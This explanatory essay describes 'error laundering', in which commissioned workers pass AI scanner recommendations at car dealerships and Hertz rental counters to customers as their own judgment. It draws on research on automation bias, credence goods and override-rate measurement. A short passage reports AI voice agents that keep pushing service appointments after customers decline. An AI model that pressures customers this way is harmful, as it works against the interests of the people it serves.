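# AI errors passed on to customers by front-line workers with sales incentives

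## How a computer's mistake becomes a person's advice

Businesses increasingly use software to advise the workers who serve their customers. At a car dealership, software grades photographs of brakes and tires, and a service adviser tells the owner what work the car needs. A pharmacist sees a safety warning on the screen while filling a prescription. Call-center workers use agent-assist software, which suggests what to say or offer during a call, and bank staff pass on loan decisions made largely by a model. In each case, the worker is an intermediary between the system and the customer. A recommendation is whatever the system proposes, whether a repair, a warning, a product, a script line, a price or a loan decision. Some recommendations are wrong, and some intermediaries have a sales incentive, meaning a commission, bonus, quota, ranking or job security that depends on selling, approving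 or serving more.

In an invented example, a woman takes her car to a repair shop for an oil change. Software misclassifies a shadow in a photo of her front brake pads as wear. "Your front pads are nearly gone," the adviser tells her. She asks whether he is sure. "I see this every day," he says, and she pays $400 to replace pads that had two years left in them.

The error passes from the camera to the customer and then into the shop's files. The software processes an image, and the screen shows "replace front pads" with no confidence figure. The adviser reads this and either doesn't look at the pads himself or looks and keeps quiet. Either way, he passes up an override, which is a worker's decision to depart from the recommendation. The customer then hears the recommendation as a professional's opinion. She can't ask whether anyone checked the camera's reading, because she doesn't know there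 was one. The shop's software logs the visit as pads recommended and pads sold. Someone at the dealership or the software vendor later uses that log to judge how well the camera works or to train its next version.

This is error laundering, in which a system's mistake reaches the customer as a person's judgment. Nobody corrects the mistake because its source is hidden. The adviser can do this without lying, just by not mentioning the camera. If he also presents the camera's result as his own expertise, for example by saying "I see this every day", he is masking, which means hiding the machine's part in the decision. If he had told the customer that the camera flagged the pads and that he hadn't looked at them himself, she might still have paid the $400, but she would have known what to question.

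### Two neighboring ideas

Error laundering is similar to two published concepts and easy to confuse with them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an accident on a human operator who had little control over the automated system involved. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, and the technology's reputation is preserved. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. The control room gave them no direct reading of the water level in a key tank, and managers had ignored a recurring filter problem, yet within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

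Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software fault led to massive overdoses in the 1980s. Crumple zones tend to form immediately after a publicized disaster. Elish suggests that the manufacturer took the blame partly because the story reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault.

The second concept, agency laundering, moves responsibility in the opposite direction. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a party that hides its own responsibility behind a process. Under their five-part definition, the party is responsible for some domain; gives a process, person or other entity a causal role there; credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability; thereby obscures its own causal role; and as a result fails to account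 properly for what happened. Their small example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it. She would not be laundering her agency if she appointed the same committee out of a commitment to shared governance, because she would then have only the appointment to answer for. Their larger example is the Houston school district, which dismissed teachers based on a proprietary score that the teachers could not audit.

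In a crumple zone, everyone can see the harm, and the nearest human takes the blame for the machine. In agency laundering, everyone can see the machine, and an organization stands behind it. In error laundering, the customer sees the person but not the machine, and usually nobody is blamed because nobody has noticed the error. This can happen without a culprit, since an adviser who sincerely believes what the camera reports launders its errors as thoroughly as one who doesn't.

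Rubel and colleagues discuss a very similar case, that of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer-generated risk score. The judge explained that his own assessment of Loomis's conduct agreed with the score. Rubel and colleagues observe that if the judge was finding reasons to justify the score, his explanation would obscure the tool's role, whereas agency laundering would obscure the court's.

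One event can also move from one category to another once the customer learns of the mistake. Suppose a second garage tells the woman that her old pads were fine. The dealership can then fire the adviser, which makes him a crumple zone, or its manager can tell her that the software made the decision and is very accurate, which is agency laundering.

### Why she probably won't find out

Economists call goods "credence goods" when buyers cannot judge, even after buying them, whether they needed them. Examples include repairs, dental work and financial advice. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates the possible abuses with a leaking cooler in a car. The mechanic overtreats if he replaces the whole cooler when a new gasket would have fixed the leak, undertreats if he changes only the gasket when the cooler needed replacing, and overcharges if he changes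 the gasket but bills for a cooler.

Customers notice undertreatment more easily than overtreatment. If the repair was too small, the cooler leaks again within days and the customer comes back angry. After overtreatment the car runs perfectly, as it would have with the cheaper repair, and the customer may even be grateful.

The theory that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review also explains why pay matters so much. Where customers can at least verify which service they received, a market can in principle eliminate overtreatment through equal markups, because a mechanic who earns the same profit on a gasket as on a cooler has no reason to prefer either. A commission on parts sold undoes this, because the adviser earns nothing for telling a customer that their brake pads are fine.

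Evidence that experts respond to such incentives predates AI. In one field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In an audit of life insurance agents in India, as few as 5% of recommendations suited the customer, and agents favored products that raised their commissions. Undercover visits to garages have found the same behavior. Pay may not be the only cause. In a laboratory experiment, professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services more often than other participants did, possibly because of rules of thumb they had learned in training. Repair shops sold unnecessary work before the computer was involved, but the computer can give an adviser a reason to sell that he did not have to make up.

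### Believing the machine, and refusing to

The adviser may also just trust the camera. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the classic demonstration comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75% complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people never consult contrary evidence within reach, as when an adviser doesn't walk over to the car. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as when an adviser looks at a thick brake pad and concludes that the camera must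 be right.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. Other findings are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the negative studies used experts on tasks from their own field, and the positive studies that also used such experts found much weaker effects. Many of the other participants were online crowd workers trying to finish quickly, and the survey attributes their bias to a lack of incentive to review the AI's advice properly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes.

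If the incentive to check is what protects experts from a computer's mistakes, a commission interferes with that protection, even for mechanics and pharmacists, who are experts doing their own jobs. A worker on commission has good reason to look for faults the camera missed but little reason to question the faults it reported.

People can also trust algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that forecasters who had watched a statistical algorithm perform often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had done better. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake, a tendency called algorithm aversion. An adviser who has seen the camera reject three good sets of pads in a week might start ignoring it altogether, including when it is right. A later meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than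 80,000 participants, summarized by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment, and otherwise tend to avoid it.

Algorithm aversion could give customers some crude protection, though it is usually described as harmful because it leads people to reject good advice. A customer who knew that her brakes had failed a camera inspection, and had heard of such cameras getting it wrong, might ask for a second check. Error laundering prevents this by hiding the camera's role from her.

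### Four reasons an error gets through

A worker who passes on a wrong recommendation may do so because of pay, deference, lack of authority, or lack of time or knowledge. These causes look the same to the customer, but they leave different evidence, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

Pay contributes to the problem when a worker could recognize the error but gains by letting it stand. The incentive need not be a commission. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019 based on automated income matching. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number they issued, and many employees sent them out without a proper review. The EDPS also reports experiments with 1,400 professionals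 in hiring and lending, who tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit.

Deference covers the strong form of automation bias and much of the weak form. The worker could object, and may have the time to, but believes the machine. Police in Durham, England, could overrule a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the score. Unlike an adviser swayed by pay, a deferential one accepts a wrong "fine" as readily as a wrong "replace".

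A worker who lacks the authority to override a computer may pass on output they know is wrong. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people who must file a report after every override may also leave a bad output alone when they doubt they could justify the change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a demanding test of real authority, which is that overriding should not harm a worker's career where the employer measures throughput. By that test, many front-line workers have less authority than their job descriptions suggest. *Keeping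 an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that such arrangements create an illusion of human control because they give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it.

The effects of pay and lack of authority are hard to separate, since the fear of losing one's job belongs to both. A rough test is whether the worker corrects an error that would lose the company a sale. A worker on commission has every reason to correct it, while a worker without authority has to pass it on like any other error.

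Other workers would correct the error but have no time to look for it, or don't know enough to recognize it. The Polish advisers also had heavy workloads and little training. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. That seems right, because a person with ten seconds per case is not placing too much trust in the computer. *Stuck on Suggestions* reviews mixed findings on whether moderate time pressure makes people more prone to automation bias.

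Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI's output rises sharply as errors become rarer, because nearly all of the effort goes into confirming correct outputs. An adviser whose pay depends only on sales earns nothing for that effort.

Sterz and colleagues reach nearly the same list by asking what a person needs to oversee a system effectively. They say the person needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Authority, knowledge and pay correspond fairly well to three of these. Deference is harder to place because they treat automation bias mainly as damaging a person's knowledge of the situation, but allow that it could also be a lapse of self-control or of intention.

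### The same override rate, with very different results

The override rate can be a badly misleading measure of how often workers pass on the software's mistakes. It is the share of all recommendations that workers override, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. It is the obvious measure to use, and it is easy to compute because the software already logs overrides.

In an invented example, a system checks 1,000 cars, and customers accept whatever the worker tells them. The system marks 300 cars "replace", 60 of them wrongly, and 700 "fine", 40 of them wrongly. Workers with no stake in the outcome reverse half of each kind of error. Workers on commission reverse only 3 of the 60 wrong "replace" verdicts but 20 of the 40 wrong "fine" verdicts, and they also turn 27 correct "fine" verdicts into sales.

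| | Machine alone | Neutral workers | Workers on commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "replace" verdicts reversed (of 60) | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong "fine" verdicts reversed (of 40) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct "fine" verdicts turned into sales (of 660) | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Total overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Unneeded replacements | 60 | 30 | 84 |
| Missed replacements | 40 | 20 | 20 |

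The neutral workers and the workers on commission both override 5% of the machine's recommendations, but with different results. The neutral workers cut the machine's 100 errors to 50, while the workers on commission leave 104, slightly more than the machine would have made alone. Although 280 cars needed a replacement, the neutral shop sells 290 and the shop with commission sells 344. A manager who saw only the override rate would wrongly conclude that both groups exercise the same independent judgment.

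The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong recommendations that workers stop before they reach the customer, is a better measure. It is 50% for the neutral group and 23% for the group on commission. But it leaves out the 27 correct verdicts that became sales. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how people use AI has to measure both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory for a similar purpose. The theory separates sensitivity (how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how inclined they are to report an error), whereas an override rate mixes the two.

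An easier improvement is to calculate the override rate separately for "replace" and "fine" verdicts, which a shop could do from its existing logs. Neutral workers reverse 10% of "replace" verdicts and about 3% of "fine" ones, while workers on commission reverse 1% and nearly 7%. Commission produces this imbalance, but finding it in a shop's logs would only be grounds for suspicion, because honest workers would show the same pattern if the camera missed many faults and rarely reported false ones. Somebody would have to inspect the brakes to find out which explanation was right. The same caution applies to any override rate that a pharmacy or a bank publishes. A rate of 5% is excellent if the system is wrong 5% of the time and the workers found exactly those cases, but dreadful if the system is wrong 30% of the time.

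### When the sale counts as proof

The last step in the chain, from the sales record back to the system, can make all of this worse if the shop or its vendor treats a completed sale as confirmation that the recommendation was correct. This is tempting because the sales log is free, while a proper inspection costs money.

In the shop with commission, 297 of the 300 "replace" verdicts ended in a sale, so the log shows the camera to be right 99% of the time when it calls for a replacement. It is actually right 80% of the time. With neutral workers the log would show 90%, which is closer but still too high. The camera therefore looks most accurate in the shop whose workers correct it least. The log records the three wrong verdicts that those workers did reverse as lost sales for the adviser and false alarms for the software.

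The log also shows 47 cars that the camera judged "fine" but whose drivers were sold pads anyway, and the camera was right about 27 of them. A vendor that trained the next version on this log would teach it that 57 needless replacements were right and 27 correct "fine" verdicts were wrong, and both errors would push it toward recommending more replacements. Customers' refusals would not correct the data, because a driver who can't afford pads this month looks the same in the log as one whose pads were fine.

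Later complaints will correct only some of these entries. The 20 worn sets that everybody missed will eventually squeal or fail, and some of those drivers will come back, so the shop will learn that the camera should have flagged their brakes for replacement. Drivers whose brakes were replaced unnecessarily have no such reason to return, so those errors will stay in the log. Even an honest effort to update the log with later complaints would therefore train the system to recommend more replacements.

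Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors aggregate results and retrains or redesigns the system. Systemic oversight should catch the errors that the worker at the counter lets through. But if its data consist of what that worker sold, the worker's incentives will bias it too.

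## AI inspection at the car dealership

Many car dealerships now use cameras to inspect customers' cars, and the person who presents the results usually earns commission. UVeye, an Israeli company founded in 2016, is a large supplier of these scanners. It says it has more than 1,000 systems worldwide and scans over 3.5 million vehicles a month (Auto Dealer Today, 2026), though it also sells to rental companies, fleets and auctions. According to Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI*, LaFontaine Automotive Group opened its first scanning lane in September 2026. It plans to install scanners at all 43 of its Michigan dealerships and to scan any Michigan driver's car for free.

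### From the camera to the estimate

In Vision Systems Design's *From Clipboards to Cameras* (2025), UVeye's marketing chief, Yaron Saghiv, explained how the company's scanner inspects a car. The car rolls slowly through while more than 20 cameras photograph its tires, underbody and bodywork under flash lighting. The images go to cloud servers, where models trained on millions of vehicles check them for worn tires, leaks, rust and dents. Staff see the findings on a dashboard within moments.

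Customers can check some of these findings more easily than others. Anyone can recognize a nail in a photograph of a tire. According to UVeye's *Drive Through. Know Everything*, the software also infers misaligned wheels from uneven tread wear. Few customers could confirm that from a picture. The scanner doesn't look inside the car. Saghiv told WardsAuto that it covers around 70% of a multipoint inspection, the routine check a dealership makes during a service visit.

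The findings then move into the dealership's own software. According to UVeye, in one such product, UpdatePromise, they appear in the inspection form, where advisers can review, edit and approve the suggested services before adding them to the estimate. An adviser can therefore override the camera with a few clicks, but it is less clear that anyone will have looked at the car by then. UVeye cautions that a scan should not replace a professional inspection or a technician's judgment, yet it also advertises the integration as a way to "eliminate manual inspection steps", which would remove the check that the caution relies on.

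Software can also suggest what the adviser tells the customer. Numa, which sells dealerships AI for dealing with customers, has connected its product to UVeye's scanners. Used Car News' *Numa Integerates with UVeye* describes how the product ranks the findings by urgency, puts technical language into plain words, drafts text messages and prepares responses to common objections. When the woman with the brake pads asked whether the adviser was sure, he came up with "I see this every day" himself, but a tool like this could have written the reassurance for him.

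### What the vendors promise dealers

The vendors market these products to dealers largely as a way to sell more service. UVeye's *The MRI for Cars* promises to "uncover upsell opportunities" such as alignments, tire replacements and cosmetic repairs. It credits the scanner with a 15% increase in service work within three months at Team Toyota of Princeton, along with $100,000 of alignment repairs in 90 days. UVeye also reports that average revenue per repair order rose by $119 at Findlay Cadillac in Henderson. These sales claims have no comparison group and don't show how many of the extra repairs the cars needed.

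At Princeton, 54% of all scanned vehicles received a recommendation for new tires, which UVeye presents as a success. This figure is particularly hard to interpret. It may be a success, since cars that come in for service often have worn tires, but a camera that flagged tires too readily could produce the same rate. If only 40% of the scanned vehicles needed new tires, at least 14 of every 54 recommendations would be wrong.

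Numa's announcement goes further and says that service teams will be able to "convert 100% of inspection detections into approved work". If they did, every false alarm would become a paid repair and none would be caught. No dealer is likely to reach 100%, if only because some customers can't afford the work.

UVeye also gives managers a dashboard for monitoring how the service team uses the system. The dashboard could reveal an adviser who never opens the reports, but depending on what the manager counts, it could also make an adviser who keeps deleting bad recommendations look uncooperative.

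### What the 96% figure leaves out

When Vision Systems Design asked about accuracy, Saghiv said that UVeye identifies 96% of vehicle defects, compared with 24% for manual inspections. This is the vendor's own comparison, and he didn't explain how it was measured. Carscoops later reported that the company claimed "96 percent accuracy" and noted that the announcement didn't explain the calculation.

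A detection rate differs from an accuracy rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cars need new tires and the camera finds 96% of them, or 192. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 800 good cars, or 16, then 8% of its recommendations are wrong. If it wrongly flags 20% of the good cars, or 160, then 45% of its recommendations are wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise 96% detection in either case, but a customer who hears "you need tires" should be much more skeptical in the second.

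No public source appears to give an independent false-positive rate for dealership scanners, or to report how often advisers override the scanner or customers decline what it recommends. UVeye says it tests its AI to reduce false positives but gives no rate. Dealers probably already have much of the missing information, since their software handles advisers' edits and customers' approvals.

### How advisers earn their money

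NADA, the US dealers' association, classes service adviser as a commission-based job and puts average pay at $96,561 in 2024. Kimoby, a company that writes for dealerships about adviser pay, lists three common pay plans: a base salary plus bonus, straight commission, and a draw, which is an advance against future commission. It puts the usual commission at 5% to 10% of gross profit, based on what working advisers report. This is a rough figure from a weak source, but it fits the advice in *How Should You Pay Service Advisors?* by NCM Associates, which trains dealers. NCM recommends pay that depends entirely on incentives, with a guaranteed draw as a minimum.

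Some advisers also receive "spiffs", extra payments for selling a particular product. Auto Dealer Today gives tires as an example and says the money can come from the carmaker, a vendor or the dealership. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that service advisers count as salesmen under federal labor law and are exempt from overtime pay, according to SCOTUSblog's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro*.

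Small commissions per car can add up. UVeye reports that gross profit per repair order at Findlay Cadillac rose by $79, along with the $119 in revenue. At Kimoby's commission rates, the added profit would earn the adviser $4 to $8 per car, or roughly $60 to $120 a day for someone who handles 15 cars.

Advisers may also pass on a wrong recommendation because they lack time or knowledge, even when they aren't thinking about commission. Numa's chief executive says that advisers often manage dozens of customers at once and don't always know how to explain technical findings. Lack of authority is a less likely explanation, at least on paper, because the inspection form lets advisers change the camera's recommendations.

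### When the AI calls the customer itself

Dealers also use AI to sell service without an adviser. Consumer Reports' *How Car Dealerships Are Using AI to Upsell Service* examines voice agents that answer the phone, book appointments and call customers with offers. On the demonstration calls Consumer Reports heard, an agent named Pam was polite but always offered an alternative when someone gave a reason for declining an appointment. Other companies advertise tools for selling more service or a new car to customers who come in for a safety recall.

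These agents may well sell people things they don't need, but that isn't error laundering, because no worker adopts the machine's advice as their own. The closest risk is that a customer mistakes a human-sounding agent for a person. In the service lane, the customer may not think to question the software because the adviser is a person.

Michael Crossen, who manages auto testing at Consumer Reports, advises owners to pay only for the scheduled services in the owner's manual and to ask why if a dealer recommends anything else. This works well when a dealer offers to flush a fluid early. It is less useful for judging a scanner's tire results, because tire wear depends on how and where people drive. For expensive repairs that sound reasonable, Consumer Reports suggests a second opinion, which would also work for repairs recommended after a scan.

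### Selling repairs before the cameras

In undercover tests from before the scanners, much of the garages' bad advice came from missing real faults. The economist Henry Schneider took a used Subaru to 40 garages after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant. He told each garage that the car sometimes didn't start, a symptom that pointed directly to the cable. Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) reports that only 27 of the 40 told him about the cable and only 11 mentioned the low coolant. Schneider's published study (2012) also found widespread overtreatment and no sign that the prospect of repeat business made garages behave better.

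A Canadian test with the same fault shows overselling more clearly. The Automobile Protection Association and a television program loosened the battery cable on two otherwise perfect cars and took them to 19 repair shops. According to CTV News, six shops found and tightened the cable, and four couldn't find the problem but did no unnecessary work. The other nine recommended or carried out repairs the car didn't need.

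*What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) analyzes a larger and more standardized test run by Germany's automobile club, the ADAC. Experts planted five faults in each car, such as a loose exhaust and a misdirected headlight, before sending it for an inspection. Of 134 garages, six (4.5%) charged for a repair they hadn't done. Half of those six were in serious financial trouble, compared with 12% of the rest, though six cases are too few to establish much about causes. The 4.5% covers only billing for repairs that weren't done, so it excludes any garage that replaced a perfectly good part and billed for it honestly. On the same measure, Schneider's figure was 3 of 51 visits, or 6%.

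In the German test, the mechanics found an average of 4.2 of the five faults, or 85%, whereas UVeye says manual inspections find 24% of defects. Both numbers could be correct, because the German faults were all on the carmakers' inspection lists, and a count of defects that included every small scratch would give any mechanic a low detection rate. The 24% therefore depends heavily on what UVeye counted.

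The best-known case of sales targets in auto repair is Sears. In June 1992 California's Department of Consumer Affairs accused the retailer of systematically selling unnecessary work at its auto centers, after the centers sold such work to undercover investigators on 34 of 38 visits. Sears had recently put its service advisers on commission and given them quotas for particular items, including alignments, springs and brake jobs. A spiff (sales bonus) for tires is similar to those quotas. The company denied any intent to deceive, but its chairman conceded that the incentives and goals had created an environment in which mistakes happened. Sears dropped the commissions and later settled. The case never produced a clean comparison of advisers with and without quotas, so it is plausible but unproven that the targets were to blame.

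Jackson and Schneider's *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (2013) offers better evidence on the effect of pay. It compares the work of 108 mechanics at 11 shops in an American repair chain before and after 17 raises in commission. Raising the rate by one percentage point increased revenue by about 12%, although the mechanics didn't work longer hours or do more repairs per visit. They sold more of the expensive repairs and fewer of the cheap ones. The total value of the repairs they recommended didn't rise, so the extra revenue seems to have come from persuading customers to accept more of them, which Jackson and Schneider call a "pushy salesman" effect.

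The same study describes what may be the closest forerunner of the scanner. At three of the shops, the owner asked mechanics to fill in a detailed inspection checklist and hand it to a supervisor. They did so for about a third of cars. Revenue rose by 20%, and the value of recommended repairs rose by about half. Putting wipers and lights first on the checklist led to more repairs of those parts, and putting tires first led to more tire repairs. The checklists raised revenue more among mechanics with higher commission rates.

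When the trial ended, the mechanics stopped using the checklists and revenue fell back. Jackson and Schneider calculate that the mechanics had earned about $19 an hour for the extra inspection time, barely more than their usual $17, for what was probably harder work. A scanner inspects the car without taking up a mechanic's time, so it would probably raise sales as the checklists did and continue to do so, especially where commissions are high. It is unclear whether customers would benefit, because nobody checked whether the additional repairs were necessary. Customers were just as likely to return within six months, which could mean either that they had needed the work or that they never found out they hadn't.

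### Experiments on experts who can use AI

In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, Erlei and Meub (2024) tested a version of the idea that more accurate diagnosis leads to more honest treatment. In their experiment with 300 online participants, three "experts" competed for three customers over 25 rounds. Each customer had a 40% chance of having a big problem and otherwise had a small one. An expensive treatment fixed both, and a cheap one fixed only the small problem. Skilled experts diagnosed correctly 75% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, but customers couldn't tell them apart.

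Experts also set their prices. They always earned 40 coins on the expensive treatment, but could choose to earn 20, 40 or 60 on the cheap one. Earning 40 on both gave them no financial reason to cheat, while earning 60 on the cheap treatment rewarded undertreatment. After ten rounds, experts in some groups could rent an algorithm for 10 coins a round, and the fee was automatically passed on to their customers. The algorithm raised diagnostic accuracy to as much as 90%, but experts could ignore it. In the other groups, experts could pay to improve their own diagnostic skill by the same amount.

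Skilled experts were much less likely than unskilled ones to rent the algorithm, but there was no such difference when the purchase improved their own skill. In a second experiment, many skilled experts thought that customers would take the algorithm as a sign of incompetence, which suggests why fewer of them rented it. The difference between skilled and unskilled experts disappeared when they had only one round left and therefore no reputation to build.

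Investing in the algorithm did not lead experts to set more honest prices either. Theory suggested that experts with better diagnoses would move toward prices that earned them the same from every treatment, but investing tended to push them toward prices that rewarded undertreatment. Dealerships usually have the opposite incentive, to sell too much, and the dealer rather than the adviser buys the scanner. But here too, better information about the car doesn't change what the adviser earns from it. The finding about reputation also suggests a motive for masking. Customers in the experiment could see who had rented the algorithm, but an adviser who worries about looking incompetent can use the camera without telling the customer.

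Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, let human experts delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to a large language model. Four experts competed for four customers in a single round. On average, half of the customers had a big problem. Every expert received a perfectly accurate diagnosis, so any mistreatment was a choice. Customers received 10 points if the treatment worked and 1.6 if they stayed out of the market. Treatment cost the expert either 2 or 6 points.

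Most experts delegated to the model, and more did so when they could choose its objective. They most often chose to maximize either the total gain for both sides or their own earnings. When customers could see the objective, they went in large numbers to experts who had chosen the total gain, and the market outperformed one with only humans. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden.

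These experts gave up the decision entirely, unlike an adviser who presents a scan. But the amount of wear at which a scanner recommends new tires is comparable to an objective. A dealer could tell customers what that threshold is and who chose it. Erlei's results suggest that this disclosure might even win business if customers had reason to believe it.

### The case for the scanners

Carscoops argues that the scanners' photographs help honest advisers explain real problems and make it harder for dishonest ones to invent faults. A camera also applies the same standard to a nervous first-time owner as to a customer who knows about cars. Given how many garages missed the problem with Schneider's coolant, a system that finds more real faults would help some customers a great deal, even if it also sold more repairs.

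The argument from photographs is strongest when the scan goes directly to the customer. She knows that a machine inspected her car, and she can look at the evidence and show it to another mechanic. That would undo much of the error laundering. The photographs would help less if the adviser edited the report first or the customer saw only the finished estimate.

Photographs are also better evidence of a car's condition than of the work it needs. A picture can show worn tread, but whether to replace the tire now or in 10,000 miles is a judgment. UVeye tells dealers that visual proof raises approval rates. That would help customers when the recommendation is right, but presumably it would also lead them to approve more wrong ones. Photographs don't settle every dispute about what is visible either, as Hertz customers' complaints about UVeye's scanners show.

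Consistency doesn't prevent overselling either. If the threshold is too strict, the camera will apply it to every car, and the dealership will oversell to all customers equally. Advisers can also apply the standard selectively, by deleting the recommendations that customers are likely to resist and keeping the profitable ones.

Even the freedom to take a report elsewhere could lead a dealership to recommend larger repairs. *Searching for Treatment* (Obradovits and Plaickner, 2020) presents a theoretical model of an expert whose customers can use his diagnosis to buy a small repair cheaply from someone else. This limits what he can charge for small repairs, so he may be tempted to recommend a large one that only he can provide. Similarly, a dealership that loses tire sales to a discount shop might look harder for suspension problems. The model assumes that experts always diagnose correctly,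 and it doesn't measure how often they give in to the temptation.

### What would settle it

Tires would be a good place to start, because a mechanic can measure tread depth with a cheap gauge in about a minute. Someone with no stake in the sale could measure a random sample of scanned cars, including both cars the camera flagged and cars it passed, without seeing the camera's results. Measuring 400 flagged cars would be enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within about five percentage points. The expense would be trivial for a company that scans millions of vehicles a month.

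That would test only the camera. A test of the adviser would compare the original scan, the edited estimate and the final bill for each car, with the results grouped by how the adviser is paid. If advisers on salary deleted 30% of the false alarms and those on commission deleted 5%, with similar cars and workloads, pay would be the most likely explanation. If both groups deleted 5%, deference to the AI or lack of time would be more plausible, and changing the commission would probably achieve little.

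Neither measurement would show whether scanners leave customers better off, but researchers could test this by repeating the German test at dealerships with and without scanners, using some cars with known faults and some with none. Advisers with scanners should recommend less unnecessary work on the sound cars if the scanners restrain dishonesty, and more if the scanners mainly give them more things to sell. The result could easily be mixed, with advisers who have scanners finding more of the known faults but also selling more unneeded tires. Whether customers were better off would then depend on the size of each effect.

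## Rental-car damage scanners and staff who cannot overrule them

Car rental companies use the same kind of scanner as dealerships, but to bill customers for damage. Hertz lost $2.9 billion in 2024, according to Fortune. It installed its first UVeye scanner at Atlanta's airport that fall and announced a wider rollout in April 2025. It hoped to have scanners at 100 of its roughly 1,600 US airport locations by the end of the year, and had reached ten airports by late August.

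Before Hertz used AI to detect damage, an earlier chief executive, Mark Frissora, planned to prove it with high-resolution photographs, according to ABA Journal's *Hertz to Use Digital Scan to Assess Renters for Car Damage*. Hertz was losing about $170 million a year in damage it couldn't recover, and Frissora said that with photographs "there will be no discussion".

### From the scan to the bill

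A scanner takes images of the car when it leaves the lot and when it returns, and the AI compares the two sets. According to The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding on your rental* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, Hertz's system then writes the damage report and sends it automatically. An employee reviews the report only if the customer objects after receiving the bill.

On top of the repair, Hertz charges a processing fee, which it defines as the cost of detecting and estimating the damage, and an administrative fee for handling the claim. It offers a discount for quick payment. Customers who object start with a chatbot. In June 2025, the chatbot could flag a claim for a live agent to review later, but could not connect the customer to one. Hertz told The Washington Times (2025) that a live agent reviews every disputed claim. This does not contradict the complaints,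 because the review can come after the discount has expired.

*This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) describes a customer named Patrick who returned a Volkswagen in Atlanta with a one-inch scuff on a wheel. Within minutes Hertz billed him $440, made up of $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 for administration. Hertz offered him $52 off if he paid within two days, or $32.50 off within a week. He emailed a question instead, and a reply could take up to ten days. Patrick doesn't seem to have denied the scuff was there, so the scanner may well have been right. He complained about the price and the difficulty of reaching anyone to discuss it.

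The second bill is more likely to have been a machine error. Kelly Rogers and her husband returned a minivan to the same airport in July 2025. They saw no damage, and they said a Hertz employee inspected the van and didn't flag any. After they went through airport security, they got a notice in Hertz's app that the scanner had detected a dent in a door. The bill was $195 ($80 for the repair and $115 in fees), or $130 if they paid within a day. "It could have been a shadow," Rogers told the newspaper. Hertz reviewed the case and confirmed a new dent. It is hard to tell who was right, because the employee could have missed a small dent, and a reviewer looking at the same image could have repeated the scanner's mistake.

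The discount makes it financially risky to object. If objecting means losing the discount, Rogers could pay $130 now or risk paying $195 later, so an objection would save her money on average only if she had a better than one-in-three chance of winning, not counting the value of her time. For Patrick, the break-even chance was about 12%. The travel site AutoSlash puts the typical discount at about 30%, closer to Rogers's. Paying may therefore be sensible even for a customer who is certain that the car was undamaged. Hertz's records would then show an undisputed claim, but that would not be evidence that the scanner was accurate, just as a repair shop's sale is not proof of a fault.

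### Employees who blame the scanner

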